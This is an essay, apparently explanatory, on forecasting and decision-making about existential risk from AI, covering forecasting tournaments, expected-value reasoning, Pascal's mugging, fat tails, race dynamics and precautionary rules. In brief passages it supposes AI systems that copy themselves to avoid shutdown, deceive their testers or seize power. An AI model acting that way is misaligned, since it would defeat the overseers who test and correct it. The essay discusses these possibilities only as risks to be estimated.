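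Other defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still make a judgement about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. A reader objected beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. The objection is sound, because discrediting an estimate of 10% doesn't show that the risk is 0.01%.

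Probability estimates can also be useful to people who don't believe them. Suppose Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 10%. Ana says she would raise her estimate to 2% if an AI system shut down a national power grid, and Ben says he would raise his to 11%. Their answers show that the attack would greatly surprise Ana, while Ben already thinks it could well happen. They can now argue about how likely such an attack is, a disagreement that events could settle within a few years.

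### What happened when forecasts came due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that have answers so far. They include forecasts for four AI benchmarks: tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the four benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

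The forecasters were sometimes too optimistic about technology as well as too cautious. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

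Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

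Faster progress means dangerous systems might exist sooner, and the institute's 2026 panel gave a higher chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid. But this doesn't show that the people most worried about extinction were right. A forecaster who misjudged when AI would solve hard problems can still be right about what it will do afterwards. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, even though it has become very capable in tests.

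The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term dangers. With only 38 questions, this can't rule out a weak connection, but for now, knowing who was most accurate doesn't help us decide whose extinction estimate for 2100 to believe.

### AI models as forecasters

The institute now also asks AI models for the probability of an AI catastrophe, so their forecasting skill matters too. Its ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions from data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from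 superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions.

The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute must estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result, but the institute also admits that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Contests with live opponents nevertheless point the same way as the test. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals at the forecasting site Metaculus beat the ten best AI systems by about 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans in the Metaculus Cup, another of the site's contests.

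These questions resolve within weeks or months. Nobody has scored an AI model's forecast for 2100, so a model could exaggerate or play down distant dangers without losing its place in the rankings. Alexander also notes that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. A government deciding on a safety law needs answers to such questions. He adds that AI forecasters underestimate AI. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

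### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk because they have never properly heard the other side. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were experts suggested by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. They all read, talked and made forecasts for eight weeks, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

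The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their numbers said the project's arguments weren't the reason. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. On this evidence, most of the disagreement will remain whatever happens by 2030.

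The two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance of some very bad outcome, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

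The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. Each side was in effect choosing a reference class, and discussion could not show which one AI belongs to. The study shows that careful argument among informed people can leave their estimates more than a hundredfold apart, but it doesn't show how a more typical group would behave, because the institute had picked people for their disagreement.

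### Allowing for a flawed argument

A person who has a careful argument for a very low probability may feel that none of this applies. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it does. An argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The overall probability is then

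P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. We think the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and that if it is unsound the chance of catastrophe is 5%. The result is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0059,

or 0.59%. This is almost six times the argument's own figure, and about 85% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

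Ord and colleagues suggest judging how likely an argument is to be sound by assessing its theory, its model and its calculations separately. If we are 97% sure of the theory, 95% sure that the model applies it properly and 98% sure of the arithmetic, we can be about 90% sure that the argument is sound. Errors occur even in serious work with high stakes. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

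Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the chance of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the estimate. Two researchers later found a flaw, by which time the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had relied on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Correcting the flaw, however, gave a risk below one in a trillion per year, so a mistake in a reassuring argument doesn't always mean that the danger is greater.

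The result therefore depends heavily on the invented 5% in the AI example. Changing it to 0.1% brings the total back to 0.1%, while changing it to 20% raises the total to 2.09%. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* warns against giving implausible claims a noticeable probability without substantial evidence, since even a 1% chance of an enormous loss can dominate a decision. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and modestly offers a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Ignorance about a danger is a poor reason for choosing 5%, and anyone who uses the formula has to defend that number separately.

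The correction matters most for extreme estimates. With the same 90% and 5%, a risk estimate of 10% falls only to 9.5% and Carlsmith's 5% doesn't change, but an estimate of 99% falls to 89.6%. Forecasters who give low estimates may already have allowed for their own mistakes, in which case applying the formula would count the same doubt twice.

A second, independent argument helps more than extra confidence in the first. If two arguments for safety each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Physicists gave three separate reasons why a later collider would not produce a dangerous black hole. For AI, a developer might combine evidence that a system would not try to escape with evidence that it couldn't escape if it tried. This would help only if the two kinds of evidence were independent, and a system that deceived its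 testers could invalidate both.

### When an average misleads

Someone who multiplies several uncertain steps, as Carlsmith did, faces a different problem. The economist Alex Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that human-level AI is invented. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates first multiplied the average answers and got an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an AI system out of human control. He then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the chosen answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher.

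The results bunch at the low end because one low answer is enough to make the whole chain unlikely, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. If one step drops to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product falls to 1.3%, since multiplying by 100% changes nothing.

Bates summarised the results with their geometric mean, 1.6%. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and it gives small values much more influence than an ordinary average does. Whether 1.6% or 18.7% is the better summary depends on the question. Suppose a coin toss has decided whether a bridge has a 0.1% or a 20% chance of collapsing today. The geometric mean is 1.4% and the ordinary average is 10.05%. A traveller who has to cross now faces a 10.05% chance of collapse, not 1.4%. But neither possible bridge has a 10% risk, so the average describes both poorly,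 and it would be worth paying an engineer to find out which one is there.

Bates similarly calls for more research into whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, and suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI system that tried to take power. That advice is better supported than his 1.6% estimate. His 5,000 worlds are combinations of 42 people's opinions, many of these combinations match no single person's views, and he admits that the method fails when the steps are correlated.

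A forecast can be badly wrong if it ignores correlations between stages. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming six stages with a 50% chance of survival at each, but Trump won. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was to ignore the links between stages, because a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that help in the later ones. Similarly, if AI systems turn out to be hard to align with human aims, they may also be hard to contain, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent will underestimate the chance of both.

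### How numbers gain authority

A doubtful number can still influence people. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI to identify its assumptions. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 81, and at least two of them read each paper. They examined how each paper defined AI and treated time and probability, and whether it considered the political and material conditions that AI depends on.

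Calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates were very common. Bareis and colleagues call these "technologies of distance", a phrase from the historian Theodore Porter. In their account, a number seems more precise and impartial than a carefully qualified description, and it makes its author look like an expert who can calculate the future. It also creates pressure to act, because once somebody writes that a measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a certain percentage, not taking it looks irresponsible, however weak the basis for the percentage.

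They found that almost none of the papers discussed conditions such as who owns the computers, where the chips come from or what governments might do. Most treated AI as developing by itself. This criticism is fair and useful, because a forecast about AI in 2050 is partly a forecast about factories, electricity and law. Jasanoff's complaint that experts' methods leave out whatever doesn't fit them applies here too.

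### Should attention move elsewhere?

Bareis and colleagues conclude that attention should shift from the worst imaginable outcomes to how AI is embedded in society. They describe the futures in these papers as closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Wishful worries are problems that it would be nice to have compared with today's.

The timing of their search weakens this verdict, because all 81 papers predate the progress of 2025 and 2026 that surprised most forecasters. The philosopher David Thorstad, in one of the few papers the reviewers praise for realism, argued that slowing improvements in hardware and falling research productivity make explosive growth in machine intelligence implausible. Two years of fast progress don't refute him, because physical limits may still slow progress later, but a policymaker should want newer evidence.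 The reviewers also acknowledge that their databases don't cover every scientific view. Finally, bad arguments for a danger show that better ones are needed, but they are little evidence of how large the danger is.

A more basic difficulty is that deciding to pay less attention to a danger requires judging how likely it is. Nobody who believed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade would call that a wishful worry. Bareis and colleagues prefer to speak of plausibility, but when they advise policymakers to give these dangers lower priority, they assume the danger is small enough to put aside. They don't say how small, so a reader can't check whether the advice would still hold if the evidence changed modestly.

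Their advice works better as an addition. Knowing who controls the largest data centres can help regulators act against monopoly and surveillance, and also against a system that its makers can no longer control. A focus on the present also involves assumptions, which can include predictions. For example, *The Stories We Govern By* notes that some critics of today's harms regard them as so deeply rooted that regulation seems futile.

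Defenders of numerical probabilities say they reveal assumptions that verbal estimates hide. Anyone who thinks Carlsmith was wrong to put 40% on the difficulty of building safe systems can substitute another number and see how the answer changes. A word like "plausible" or "negligible" is much harder to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and they object most to surveys that report only a total.

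Narayanan and Kapoor also use a remark by Lina Khan as a case against numbers. When she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, Khan described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. This bewildered experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic. The episode shows how differently people understand the same number. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

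## From a probability to a decision: the expected-value calculation

This autumn the mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, also a mathematician. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and the stakes were high enough that he wanted many people to think about the question. He wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

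The calculation multiplies 0.001 by about 8.2 billion people, which gives 8.2 million expected lives saved. The 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. A relative fall of 0.1% would only reduce a 10% risk to 9.99%, saving 820,000 expected lives. Gowers doesn't need to know whether the total risk is 2% or 30%, only how much of it mathematicians could remove. But he gives no evidence that they could remove 0.1 percentage points, and the result depends on that figure.

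### Why ask for a number at all

People who calculate expected value want numbers because good causes compete for time and money. Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI, and a mathematician can't spend the same year on both. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 8.2 million people would cost $41 billion, so an AI project that achieved the 0.1-point reduction for less would save lives for less money than bed nets. A project that achieved only a millionth of that reduction would have to cost less than $41,000 to do the same.

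Proponents of expected-value calculation also argue that people who refuse to state a probability still act on an implicit one. Suppose a government values all lives equally, including those abroad, and normally pays up to $5 million to prevent one death. It is offered a $10 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by AI. If that risk is *p*, the programme would save an expected 0.1 × *p* × 8.2 billion lives, and would be worth its price if *p* were above about one in 410,000. If the government rejects the programme because the probability is unknowable, it still acts as if *p* were below that threshold.

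This argument gives only an upper limit, and the minister may have had other reasons for saying no. Perhaps she doubted that the programme would work, or cared more about her own citizens than about foreigners. We can't tell which from the calculation, but it gives her critics something definite to ask about.

### Adding future generations

The eight million includes only people alive today. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that counting only them leaves out most of the loss. He quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the 99% war could have descendants for another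 billion years.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. If each lives for 100 years, the future contains

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves 100 million expected lives, and reducing it by 0.1 percentage points saves ten trillion.

Bostrom also offers a bolder estimate of 10⁵² lives, most of them lived by minds running on computers. Giving this estimate a 1% chance of being right, he values reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His own inputs give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. An error that large would ruin most calculations, but it doesn't affect this conclusion because the stakes are so large that almost any number would support it.

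The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whether the person already exists or will exist only if we act in a certain way. Someone who sees no duty to bring happy people into existence can reject the figure of 10¹⁶ and still accept the eight million. Bostrom replies to people who dismiss the danger because they can't measure it that if you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you. That reply doesn't depend on future generations either.

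### When a delay is worth it

Reducing one danger often increases another. Suppose governments are considering whether to delay a powerful AI system. Safety researchers would have more time, but less careful developers might catch up, or a pandemic might strike that the system could have helped to stop. The expected-value rule is to delay if

(risk removed − risk added) × loss > cost of delay.

The following example uses invented figures for the effects of the delay. The loss is 0.82 billion deaths, a tenth of humanity. The delay removes a tenth of the AI risk and adds 0.3 percentage points of risk by another route. The example leaves out other costs. For the AI risk, the table uses two estimates for 2050, 2% from the 2026 expert panel and 6% from the four AI models.

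| AI risk | Removed by delay | Added by delay | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.82 million lives lost |
| 6% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 2.46 million lives saved |

The delay does good if the probability of catastrophe is above 3% and harm if it is below, and serious forecasts fall on both sides of that threshold. Two other decision rules are meant to avoid relying on a single estimate: maximin, which compares worst outcomes, and minimax regret, which compares missed opportunities.

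In this example, the delay is wrong at a 2% risk and right at 6%, whether the loss on both routes is 0.82 billion deaths or 10¹⁶ lost lives. A larger loss only makes the harm done by the delay matter less. With 0.82 billion deaths at stake and a 6% risk, the delay would be a mistake if it held back a medicine and so led to three million deaths. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake and the same risk, no medicine could save enough lives to make the delay a mistake.

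The invented figures matter as much as the forecast. At both 2% and 6%, the delay would be worthwhile if it added only 0.1 points and harmful if it added 0.7. Governments might therefore learn more from studying what a delay would do than from another survey about extinction.

### How large is the future?

Thorstad accepts Bostrom's ethical assumptions for the sake of argument and disputes the arithmetic. To produce 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive ten million centuries, and surviving this one is only a start. If the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of lasting that long is

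(1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

For this to reach even 10⁻⁸, *r* has to fall to about two in a million. Many researchers who make Bostrom's kind of argument put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. The reduction Bostrom describes as a millionth of a percentage point therefore requires making every century about a hundred thousand times safer than these researchers think this one is.

People today can mainly affect the risk in their own century. If the risk of extinction in each later century is *r*, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − r)/r centuries. At 20% that is four centuries, or about four billion future lives if, as Bostrom assumes, a billion people are alive at a time. That is fewer than the number of people alive now. At 1% the figure is about 100 billion lives. The more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less they should expect to gain from removing one danger, because another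 will probably kill the people they saved.

The population may also shrink without any catastrophe. Thorstad cites demographers who project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

These corrections can reverse a policy recommendation. One study estimated that a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved, on the most favourable of its three models. When Thorstad assumed a total risk of 20% per century and counted only the reduction in risk this century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best work in global health.

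Defenders of the large numbers reply that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. If it fell to one in a million per century, survivors could expect another million centuries, and the future would again contain about 10¹⁵ lives. This restores the argument, but only by adding a forecast about the next million centuries, for which there is much less evidence than for AI in 2050. Thorstad's own model is also incomplete, because it covers extinction but not other disasters such as a permanent dictatorship. None of this changes the eight million, which counts only people already born.

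### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Large stakes cause trouble even when the arithmetic is right. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to persuade the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger says he has magical powers and will repay Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one happy day, so Pascal pays. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have offset it by promising more days.

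*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the mugging without magic, in which the mugger asks a stranger in a pub for a pint. He argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic guesses about how small everyday acts might affect it. With enough future lives at stake, he could justify almost any favour this way.

Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bargains fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero, however small, and any modest good, some prize is so large that having that chance of it is better than having the modest good for certain. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and certainly save a life, or on research that has almost no chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one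 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but thinks the alternatives are worse. Imagine a series of trades, each of which makes a prize ten times larger and lowers the chance of winning it by 1% of its current value. Each trade looks worth making, yet after 2,000 of them the chance is about one in 540 million. Anyone who doesn't want to accept odds that low has to refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to say which. Another option is to set a ceiling on how much value the world can contain, so that extra lives count for less as the total approaches it. The value of saving people today would then depend on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant.

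Most decisions about AI don't require an answer to this puzzle. Lewis (2023), in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", suggests that a probability of at least one in a million shouldn't count as a case of Pascal's mugging, since people routinely and sensibly guard against such dangers. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and crashes caused by engine failure are much rarer, but nobody thinks pilots are foolish to rehearse for engine failure.

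A high estimate of the danger doesn't by itself answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, because what matters is the chance that your action makes a difference. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines that God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and that a stranger offers to fix the toss for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

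By this test, a government whose delay reduced the risk by 0.3 percentage points would be far from a Pascal's mugging. If 1,000 mathematicians shared equally in a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, each would reduce the risk by one in a million, which is Lewis's limit, and save 8,200 expected lives. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is one hundredth of the limit. But whether an action meets the limit depends on how we divide it up. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing one road without looking adds only about an eight-in-a-million risk of injury, and people could dismiss any precaution by dividing it into small enough parts. He would therefore take a risk seriously if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing the action.

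### When the worst cases dominate

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in the economics of climate change. Suppose each step up in severity makes a disaster ten times worse. If each step is also 20 times less likely, the steps add 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on to the expected loss, and the total never exceeds 2. If each step is only five times less likely, they add 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme events falls slowly.

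Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how limited knowledge produces fat tails. People have to infer how variable the climate is from a finite number of observations that include few or no extreme events. Allowing for their uncertainty about the spread of outcomes makes the extremes more probable. Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that a given loss hurts people more when they have less. As outcomes get worse, the harm then grows faster than the probability falls, so there is no upper limit on how much people should give up now to secure slightly more consumption in the future. He called this result the dismal theorem.

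An analyst can get a finite answer by setting a floor on how bad things can become, but the answer then depends heavily on that floor, and nobody knows where to set it. Weitzman described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" and objected to setting small, imprecise probabilities to zero. His list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", though he intuitively felt that climate change was more serious. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers have a record of past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops because nature has already tried countless mutations. AI has no comparable record of past catastrophes, and nature has not already tested it.

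Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that this result requires both fat tails and the assumption that losing everything is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and no real society would. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem includes no policies. If nobody could deflect the asteroid, the worst case would be irrelevant to what we should do, even if it dominated our fears.

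Nordhaus is right that the loss should be finite, and for AI it is easy to cap. Counting only people alive today caps it at 8.2 billion deaths, and counting Bostrom's future generations raises the cap more than a millionfold. The choice between those caps is ethical and data can't settle it, which supports a weaker version of Weitzman's complaint. Weitzman also asked how the worst outcomes of climate change compare with the worst outcomes of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Delaying AI could also have disastrous effects, so pointing to a fat tail on one side isn't enough to decide.

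### Shrinking weak estimates

Another response to extravagant results is to trust rough estimates less. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores

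(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 ≈ 3.97,

while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what a person expects before seeing the evidence. Karnofsky applied the same idea to charity. Suppose experience suggests that the value of our actions averages zero and typically varies by one unit. Someone claims that an action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its typical error is also *X*. If both the prior and the error follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

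X ÷ (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Pascal's mugger would therefore do worse by promising more. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that this is a reason to calculate expected value properly, not an objection to maximising it. For example, if someone scores 150 on an IQ test, we should expect a lower score on the next one. But Ord denied that a bell curve is the right prior for cases like the mugger's. A bell curve treats enormous effects as practically impossible, so it rules out the mugger's claim largely by assumption. With a fatter-tailed prior, a large claim would keep more of its value. Karnofsky admits that people can dispute any choice of reference class for the prior, and he relies on his intuition instead of a formula.

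Funders have another reason to discount the most impressive estimate. If a funder compares many worthless projects using noisy estimates, some will look good by luck, and the funder will pick the one that looks best. Luke Muehlhauser's article *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that this leads to disappointment even when none of the estimates is biased.

In the delay example, shrinking helps only if we know which estimate is weaker. At a 6% risk, the delay removes 0.6 percentage points of risk and adds 0.3. If we halve only the first figure, the two are equal and the delay achieves nothing. But the second figure is just as weak, and if we halve both, the delay still saves 1.23 million expected lives.

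### Not knowing which way the effects run

Sometimes we can't tell whether the long-run effects of an action will be good or bad overall, which philosophers call cluelessness. Bostrom thinks that if somebody saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. In *On the Moral and Intellectual Bankruptcy of Risk Analysis*, the philosopher Don Howard uses similar cases to reject expected-value calculation altogether. He says nobody in 1905 could have predicted that Einstein's E = mc² would lead to weapons able to destroy humanity, and nobody in the 1930s could have foreseen that penicillin would help produce antibiotic-resistant bacteria. He adds that any innovation might have some catastrophic effect that nobody has imagined, so a calculation dominated by catastrophes would imply that we should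 never do anything.

In a separate blog post, *Apocalyptomania*, Howard predicted that AI would remain specialised because buyers wanted specialised systems. Companies now sell general-purpose models, and the failure of his prediction is good evidence for his view that technology is hard to forecast.

One reply is that completely unforeseeable effects cancel out. If an unimagined disaster is as likely to follow from going ahead as from holding back, it appears on both sides of the calculation and we can ignore it. This deals with the paralysis that Howard describes. It doesn't help when we have specific reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. A delay gives governments time to write rules but also gives reckless developers time to catch up, and we have no reason to assume these effects are equal. In the example, being clueless means not knowing whether the delay adds 0.1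 points or 0.7.

AI safety researchers have this problem too. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* wrote that most of them seem to think some respected projects are increasing the danger, but disagree about which ones. An expected-value calculation can average over these possibilities, but if the average is close to zero, a slight change in the weights will reverse the advice. Howard still sees value in working through the possible consequences as thoroughly and honestly as possible. Doing so at least identifies the uncertain assumption that the decision depends on and that is therefore worth investigating.

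### Waiting to learn

Investigation helps with a decision only if it could change the decision. Suppose governments think the AI risk is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, which averages to 4%. At 4%, the delay in the example removes 0.4 percentage points of risk, adds 0.3 and saves an expected 0.82 million lives. If governments have to decide now, they should choose the delay.

If a quick, free study could first establish which figure is right, they would delay at 6%, saving 2.46 million expected lives, and go ahead at 2%, losing nothing. The average saving would be 1.23 million expected lives, compared with 0.82 million without the study, so the study is worth 0.41 million. If the possible figures had been 4% and 6%, the study would have been worth nothing for this decision, because delaying is right in both cases.

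Waiting for a slow study can be worse than acting without one. Suppose that by the time the study is finished, a delay would remove only half as much risk but still add 0.3 points. If the risk is 6%, the late delay removes 0.3 points and adds 0.3, so it has no net effect. If the risk is 2%, it adds more risk than it removes. Governments that waited would therefore gain nothing from the study, whatever its result, and would give up the 0.82 million expected lives they could have saved by delaying immediately.

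Weitzman asked the same question about the climate, where greenhouse gases build up so slowly and last so long that a correction may come too late. With AI, whether a correction would come too late depends on what people are waiting to learn. A laboratory can find out before release whether a system helps users make weapons, but it might not know for certain whether a system would seize power given the chance until the system did so.

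Competition can leave companies with no reason to wait. Investment theory usually says that the more costly and irreversible a mistake would be, the more valuable it is to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fails in a race to build AI as capable as humans. Suppose the first company to release such a system wins a prize worth 100 and the second gets nothing. Whichever company is first, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them *D*. The first company can expect 100 − 0.1*D*, and the second −0.1*D*. Going first is better by 100 however large *D* is, because both companies face the same expected loss. Tan concludes that smaller disasters won't stop the race either, even if they come early enough to serve as warnings, because they leave the prize intact.

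This conclusion depends on the rival going ahead anyway and being just as dangerous. If one company's restraint led the other to hold back, the chance of disaster would fall and the two terms would no longer cancel. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of an earlier stage, when both sides can still choose to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. For a race already under way, Tan recommends making developers liable for the harm they cause, or having the winner share the prize. If the two companies in the example agreed to split the prize equally, neither would gain anything by going first, and both could wait for their test results.

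## Precautionary rules for choosing without a single probability

In the delay example, holding back a powerful AI system led to more deaths if the risk of catastrophe was 2% and fewer if it was 6%. Precautionary rules are meant for governments that have to choose without knowing which figure is right. Some only rule out certain excuses for doing nothing, while others determine which option to choose. Beck's argument that people must prevent what they can't compensate for is a reason to want such a rule, but it doesn't establish which one to use.

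### Three versions of the principle

Governments adopted the mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures where the environment faces serious or irreversible damage. This removes one argument for inaction without requiring any particular action, and a government that applied it to AI could comply by paying for a few safety tests. People have demanded absolute proof of harm before acting, though some critics call the Rio version trivial on the grounds that nobody does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had proved the connection. By the time the proof came, it was often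 too late to prevent severe damage.

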